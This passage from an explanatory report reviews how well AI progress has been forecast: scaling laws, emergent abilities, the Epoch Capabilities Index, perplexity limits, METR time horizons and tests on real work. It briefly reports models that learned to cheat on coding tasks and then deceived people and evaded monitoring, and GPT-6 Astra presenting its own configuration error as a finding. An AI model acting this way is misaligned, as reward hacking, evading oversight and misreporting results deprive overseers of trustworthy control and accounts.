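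The 2022 constants had problems too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the formula did not fit them. One cause was rounding, since even a tiny change to the exponent on D matters when D is in the hundreds of billions. The other was that the fitting program stopped too early, which also explained some implausibly narrow confidence intervals. Intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

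The new fit has a floor of 1.82 and leaves about 29% of the reducible loss after a thousandfold increase in compute, instead of 35%. The two formulas differ by only 0.04 in total loss for a model of Chinchilla's size but by 0.09 after the thousandfold increase, which shows that curves that nearly agree within the range of the data can diverge quickly beyond it.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found the same weakness when it used the original Hoffmann data to test how well the formula predicts the losses of larger runs from those of smaller ones. The formula described the whole dataset well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the smaller and larger runs grew. Hoffmann and colleagues designed it to help choose between a larger model and more data, and a formula can be good enough for that but still poorly predict the exact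 loss of a model a thousand times larger.

### Predicting GPT-4

The best-known success is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, describes fitting a curve to the losses of small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve included a floor, below which more compute would not reduce the loss. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss came out very close to it. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data.

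OpenAI also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. This extrapolation was ten times shorter, because the small models used up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. OpenAI's report also notes that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

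Another task in the report asks whether a bet that turned out badly was sensible given the odds. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones because they judged the decision by its outcome. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so a forecaster extending it would have wrongly expected GPT-4 to do worse still. OpenAI published no advance predictions for the professional exams, such as the bar exam, that got much of the public's attention when GPT-4 came out.

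Loss is easier to predict because it is an average over a huge number of tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular skill. A model can lower its loss by getting better at spelling, grammar, common phrases or the layout of a web page. Even in a chemistry text, only a few tokens depend on knowing the chemistry. A small change in average loss could therefore come from a large improvement in one rare skill or from tiny improvements in many common ones.

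### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero on adding and multiplying small numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, several families of models did no better than guessing with up to about 10^22 FLOP of training compute, but did much better with 3 to 5 × 10^23.

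In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Under exact matching, a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores the same as one that writes nonsense. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, one of them exact matching.

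Suppose, for example, that a model must get all ten steps of a task right, has the same chance of success at each step, and cannot go back and fix mistakes. Its chance of finishing the task is its chance of success at a single step raised to the tenth power.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
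| 99% | 90% |

For the same models, scores on individual steps rise steadily, while scores on the whole task barely rise until a model gets about 80% of the steps right, and then rise steeply.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a jump in a score need not mean a jump in the model's underlying ability. Wei and colleagues had reported something similar, since on several tasks the loss was already improving while the scores were still near zero. But gradual improvement helps a forecaster only if someone has found the right measure of it in advance. The jump in the score also still matters, because people usually want the whole task done. A regulator worried about a dangerous ten-step procedure, for example, cares whether a model can complete all ten steps.

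Even with the right measure, small errors in the estimate for each step lead to large errors in the forecast for the whole task. If a forecaster expects a success rate of 90% on each step, give or take 5 points, the forecast for a ten-step task runs from about 20% to 60%. In real tasks, some steps are much harder than others, and a model that can notice and correct its own mistakes will do better than the table shows.

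### Why individual scores stay hard to predict

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of long chains of steps, but their scores are hard to predict for another reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to how a model's score depends on the probability of the right answer compared with the probabilities of a few specific wrong ones. Suppose two models both give the right answer a probability of 30%. A model that spreads the other 70% evenly over three wrong answers gets the question right, while one that gives 40% to a single wrong answer gets it wrong. Forecasters therefore also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, and scaling laws for loss give no information about that.

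In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data and found that performance on a task followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup, such as using a different text to measure loss, could completely change the trend. Such forecasts can still be useful, but a forecaster needs evidence that the particular task is one of the predictable ones. For a new and dangerous ability, there may be no such evidence until models are already close to having it.

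The formulas of 2020 and 2022 cover pre-training but not reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues looked for a similar formula for it in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that success on test problems followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and then levelling off. From the early part of a run that lasted 100,000 processor-hours, they predicted its later results. However, different training methods levelled off at different success rates. Such a curve can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but predicting the next few years would also require knowing which methods researchers will invent. The test problems were also similar to the training problems, so the curves do not show how well the gains carry over to other work.

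Run-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, can change a score without further training. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, combined it with reinforcement learning. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* collects some of the early results. On a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the problems, up from 57.6% for the best earlier model. On a disguised version of the puzzle, it solved 52.8%, while earlier models had managed at most 4.3%. Nobody could have predicted these jumps from a curve of pre-training loss. Ord also finds that extra run-time compute raises scores far more cheaply than extra reinforcement learning. This makes forecasting harder still, because a model's score now depends partly on how much the tester is willing to spend.

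### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining scores from many benchmarks might give a steadier measure than single scores, which are so erratic. A combined measure can also stay useful after one benchmark saturates, meaning that it no longer distinguishes the best models, as happened with MMLU. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter about the industry, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score cannot go much above 93%. A graph of MMLU scores would therefore suggest that progress had nearly stopped in 2024.

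The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this with item response theory, a method that designers of school exams use to compare pupils who took different tests. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability and each benchmark has one difficulty, on the same scale. The value *s* sets how sharply scores on a benchmark rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer program then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the benchmarks can then be combined even though no model has taken all of them. An old model and a new one may share no benchmark, but a chain of models between them connects their scores.

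Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The original GPT-4 scores about 126 (90% interval: 115 to 133), and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, scores 147 (144 to 149).

Epoch AI reports a faster pace since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Fourteen points is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rate of 6 roughly matches the frontier's pace before the change, when the best score rose from 119 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 132 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024.

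Forecasts that extended the old trend would soon have been far too low. Starting from Gemini 1.5 Pro and adding 6 points a year gives about 141 for November 2025, but the best model that month, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154. After a year and a half, the forecast was 13 points too low, or about two years of progress at the old rate. A careful forecaster would have given a range around 141, but past data could not have shown how wide to make it, because the error came from a new method rather than random variation around the trend.

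The date when the change began is uncertain. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and estimates that the pace nearly doubled. With so few record-setting models, small changes in the scores can move the estimated date by months. Reasoning models are still the most likely cause of most of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four capability measures it examined: the index, a combined mathematics score and the length of task that models can complete.

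All three measures depend heavily on mathematics and programming, though, so they are not independent. Reinforcement learning works best in those fields because a computer can check the answers, so a general index built mostly from such tests may overstate progress in fields like law or laboratory biology. A rise from 130 to 140 also need not represent the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150, because the formula makes the steps equal only by assumption. The index is good evidence that models improved much faster than the old trend suggested, but weaker evidence about what they can do in any particular field.

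### Perplexity as a yardstick

By late 2026, compute had become a poor way to rank models. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws with Kaplan and is now Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people tended to overestimate how much compute Anthropic used. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, reports that he put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP each, and many of them far below. These included models that had advanced the frontier. For comparison, 10^26 FLOP is less than five times GPT-4's training compute and about a fifth of Grok 4's.

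On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that developers compare how well their models do this, using a measure called perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. They could agree on perplexity limits and promise not to go below each one until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Such a limit would apply however a developer achieved low perplexity, so it would cover gains from better methods that a limit on compute misses.

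Pachocki published the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, for 13 OpenAI models. The test text again came from OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

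Pretraining loss also began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, getting from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years. So it was hard to forecast when even loss, the most predictable quantity in the field, would reach a given level. A scaling law predicts loss for a given amount of compute and a fixed training method, so it cannot account for methods that nobody has developed yet.

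Some caution about the acceleration is reasonable. Ord worried that the curve's shape might come from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), which reported this, doubts that the measurement method explains the trend. It also points out that models that split text into tokens differently, or train on different data, get different scores for reasons unrelated to ability. This makes scores much harder to compare between companies than between one company's models.

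The same post quotes a more basic objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki's figures link abilities to losses only after the fact. His forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is that something important will appear, but it doesn't specify what. At the 2026 rate, a developer could get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, which leaves little time to find out what it will be.

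Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but objected to basing a limit on it. Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable because it does not include reinforcement learning. Developers held back by such a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models, and they would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. A Chinese commentary on the reply, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), cites one example, Anthropic's 2025 finding that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations.

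Kaplan's published figures make the first objection hard to dismiss. They compare OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's test text | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's scores for the four models are all within three points of Anthropic's. Under a limit of 0.89, OpenAI could have released o3 but would have had to hold back GPT-4.5, which was much weaker.

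A limit based on the capability score would have ranked the models correctly. But developers can measure that score only after training a model, whereas they can estimate its pre-training loss beforehand from much smaller runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

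## What does the trend in task length predict?

METR, the nonprofit behind the analysis of falling loss, also measures models by the time a person would need to do the same work, a more familiar unit than a capability score or a loss. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new models, plots each model's horizon against its release date. The points have risen along a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale since 2019, so forecasters extend the line to estimate when models will be able to do tasks that take a person a week or a month.

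### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times how long people take to complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first version of this work, used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people seconds, such as choosing which of four files contains commands for the computer. One 56-minute task was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

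METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and asked them to work as quickly as they could. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, because one very slow person distorts a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

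Next, AI models attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to software that lets it run commands and see the results, and gives it several attempts at every task. A program then marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is exactly 50%. The formula has the same shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but METR measures difficulty by human time instead of inferring it from the models' scores. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

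Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, β is about 0.86 and the curve gives these results:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 40 hours | 7% |

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model's chances on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the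 rest. Letting the model try repeatedly would therefore help on only some of the tasks.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a later version of the paper, Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. The 80% horizon was much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. The researchers were more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon, because tasks that happen to be easy for AI raise the estimates for all models together.

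o3 was also well above the line, which suggested that progress had sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision published in January 2026, supported this. METR increased the number of tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019 was still about 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

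Some of that speed came from the new tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days. When METR tested the same models on the new set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions make the trend line steeper, even though the models haven't changed.

In November 2025, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how long that horizon would be a year later at several growth rates.

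| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models since 2019 | 3.3 times | 16 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 6.9 times | 35 hours |
| 4 months | Often quoted in the press | 8 times | 40 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 10 times | 50 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 17 times | 87 hours |

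The choice of years affects the forecast much more than the precision of the fit does. The 95% interval for the seven-month doubling time, 166 to 240 days, gives a horizon of between 14 and 23 hours. To reach 50 hours, a forecaster had to decide that the years before 2023 were no longer a good guide, and with so few recent models, this was partly a matter of judgement.

One reason to doubt the fastest rates is that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human does not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. By METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in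 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in early 2025. Part of the rapid growth since 2024 therefore probably came from models moving through a range where longer tasks were barely harder.

That can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed fast beyond the easy stretch. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which works out to a doubling every 3.7 months.

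The human times may also be wrong, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much that would matter. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and it treats each task's length as exactly known, although the length often rests on a few attempts or an estimate. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

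The slope would change if the error grew with the length of the task. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data from METR. Kwa and colleagues may have found a similar problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. The horizon doubled about every 70 days there, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The benchmark's times are estimates for people who already know the software, and may be especially low for the easier problems.

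### Running out of long tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate is longer than those tasks and depends on a handful of results. By early 2026 the best models were close to completing most of the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated how long the rest would take them.

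METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February 2026. On 3 March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its estimates. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that interval is the same as the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The top is 12 times higher, or about 13 months of progress at a 3.6-month doubling time, so METR's tests could not show whether the new model was barely better than its predecessor or a year ahead of it.

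The results on individual tasks were more informative than the trend curve. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least once and four reliably. Based on these results, Cotra, who now works at METR, called her January forecast for the end of 2026 much too conservative.

On 8 May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the chart could no longer show how far beyond 16 hours a model had got. Under the long-run seven-month trend, leading models would not have reached 16 hours until November. The measure therefore became unreliable about six months earlier than that trend implied, while legislators and companies were relying on such tests more.

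Longer tasks take a lot of work to make. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours would need 2,400 hours, about as many as METR's entire original set required. Many attempts would also fail. On the longer tasks in the original set, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded.

Cotra raised the more basic problem that very long tasks may differ in kind from shorter ones. A team can divide a month-long software project into parts that different people build at the same time, whereas two people cannot usefully share the job of finding one bug, because each step depends on what the last one showed. METR already refuses to count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. If most month-long projects are collections of week-long ones, a model that can reliably do a week's work might be able to complete them by dividing the work among many copies of itself.

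Cotra doubted that this would fully work. People on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might itself take two months. Still, the argument makes long horizons hard to interpret. The step from one hour to three working days is probably more informative about a model than the step from a month to two years, although both are a 24-fold increase in working hours.

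### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, focused on abilities that matter for automating AI research, and used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

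The faster trend therefore predicted 2026 much better than the slower one. Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a seven-month doubling time would have raised the horizon to about 14 hours, and a 3.6-month doubling time to about 37. The measured horizon was about a working week, or 40 hours. The comparison is rough, because METR used different tasks for the later figure, and the January revision showed that new tasks can change the estimates by half. But even half the new figure would be above the seven-month trend.

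Kwa and colleagues extended their original trend and expected models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the newer rate, models would reach it in the spring of 2027.

Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and had its researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

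Models also improved on these tasks. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But a few ratings like these aren't enough to extrapolate a trend. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work whose success is hard to check.

The weaker results on judgement are to be expected, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI has warned for the same reason that the speed-up since 2024 may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's chart is therefore a better guide to the risk of cyberattacks than to risks that depend on laboratory experiments, which may take weeks to give a result. Someone breaking into a computer system can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked, so cyberattacks have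 more in common with METR's software tasks than with choosing a research direction.

### Does the trend hold for real work?

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how well its models do the work its own staff give them. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

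Two months later OpenAI published a second post in the series, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), with more modest results. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that AI agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Both statements can be true, since an agent that fails at half of its three-hour tasks may still complete a few that take days. But a manager deciding what to delegate would learn more from the 46% figure.

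In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued that these figures contradict METR's chart. He compared the 80% horizons that popular forecasts imply with those measured inside OpenAI and Google. One of the forecasts was AI 2027, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI soon surpasses human researchers.

| Source of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
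|---|---|---|
| Estimated for the same models from their ECI scores | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Estimated for the best models of 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row compares an estimate of 26.7 hours with internal horizons that work out to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. Naam did not blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they started, but thought they should now change their forecasts.

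Naam lists three objections to this comparison, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. Naam's comparison gets the long horizons in the table by converting ECI scores, not from METR's measurements, and the conversion seems to give too high a figure for the best models. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, METR's November result of about 40 hours at 50% success implies 7 to 10 hours at 80%, not 26.7. The gap with OpenAI would then be about 33 to 50 times, which is in line with the first row's comparison of the same models and still large enough to support Naam's case.

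Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case data from those two companies would understate what the best models can do. Naam used little Anthropic data because the company has published less. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). However, Epoch AI found that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were level in its own test of office work in October 2026. Anthropic may have much stronger unreleased models, but its released models are unlikely to have a large lead.

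The third objection, that some delegated tasks are impossible, could matter a great deal. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a result that is actually correct, or to use data that doesn't exist. METR removes faulty tasks from its set, but nobody does this for everyday work. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. A model with the curve in the earlier example reaches 80% on tasks 5 times shorter than its 50% horizon, but reaches 94% only on tasks 25 times shorter. The impossible tasks would therefore make its 80% horizon look 5 times shorter than it really is. If 20% of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

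The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, shrinking by only a third in the same example. An agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours probably has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. That is about a twentieth of METR's working week, so a large gap remains even on the more robust measure.

Much of this gap may come from a difference in whose time is counted. METR warns that its horizons describe what a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small number of software changes from METR's own work and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI counts the time its own researchers would need, an hour of its work could correspond to 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale. This alone would cut Naam's 33-fold gap to roughly twofold to sevenfold.

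Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved about as quickly on both. METR later found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work than when a program tests it. So METR had already documented a large gap between its tasks and real ones, and Naam is right that people who quote the chart often leave this out.

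A gap of constant size would delay the effects of AI progress without reducing them. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a 33-fold gap means an 18-month delay, so agents' performance on real work in early 2028 would match their benchmark performance in autumn 2026. Naam's finding that the gap is widening is therefore the more important part of the argument. If real-world horizons are growing much more slowly, extending METR's line gives the wrong dates for anything that depends on real work, and the error increases every year.

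The evidence for this is still limited. Four months is little more than one doubling at METR's rate, so the forecast was only that the horizon would grow about 2.2-fold between June and October. Impossible tasks also distort the 80% horizon most. And the tasks were probably changing, since OpenAI's September post describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex work. If people give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, success rates can stay flat while ability rises. A year of data on a fixed set of real tasks would provide much stronger evidence.

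### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has begun to build such a set from its employees' regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models have to find the relevant background themselves, and Epoch AI judges the results by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the results for October. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision every time. The models may have met the easier requirements first, so they may have been less than two-thirds of the way to doing the job. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry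 out.

A person still had to check everything. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A test that only checked whether the program ran would not have detected the error. In the graphic design task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of the house style but still made a chart too crowded to read easily.

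In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met the standard for an employee. The work of one small institute, Epoch AI, is a narrow sample, and its staff are judging whether a machine can do their own jobs. But they were well placed to notice success, and they found it in one task. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

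## How well did forecasts about 2026 turn out?

By December 2026, the target dates of many AI forecasts had passed, so their forecasters can be compared. A fair score must account for the probability each forecaster gave. Someone who gives each of ten events a 20% chance should expect about two to happen, so a single surprise is weak evidence against that person. Repeated surprises in the same direction are much stronger evidence.

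### Two sets of forecasts from 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay describing how AI might develop each year up to 2026. He later worked at OpenAI and then founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed the essay with him to see how accurate it was.

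Kokotajlo predicted that by 2023 training runs would cost more than $100 million and that the year's revenue would cover the expense, which it did. He expected a battle between the United States and China over chips to begin in 2024, but it began in 2022. He also predicted that in 2025 the industry would no longer care much about making models bigger and would instead have them run for longer before answering. OpenAI released the first reasoning models a few months before 2025.

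He wrongly expected AI to fill the internet with propaganda and make censorship easier, to the point that by 2026 Western liberals and conservatives would use entirely separate technology. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, because he overestimated how fast companies could build new factories.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded the essay's 35 predictions for its first three years.

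| Year described | Predictions | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

One reader judged that about one in ten of Kokotajlo's predictions was wrong for the first two years, and nearly one in three for the third. You would expect errors to increase as forecasts reach further ahead. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities and never expected every detail to come true, so nobody can check whether he was too confident.

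Numerical forecasts are easier to score. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, launched a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that they had badly underestimated progress on two of them. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model scored 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the actual figure was 50.3%. On MMLU, the academic exam, they predicted 57% and the best model reached 68%. They had also given ranges, and both results fell where they had put almost no probability. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, but slower on recognising images altered to fool the model.

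The forecasters had some excuse, because the contest's website limited how wide a range they could give and the record MATH score came out on the day their forecasts were due. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which used a tool without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50.3% by 2026. By January 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus.

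Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Despite a year's warning, the contest's professionals again gave a range for MMLU that was far too low.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

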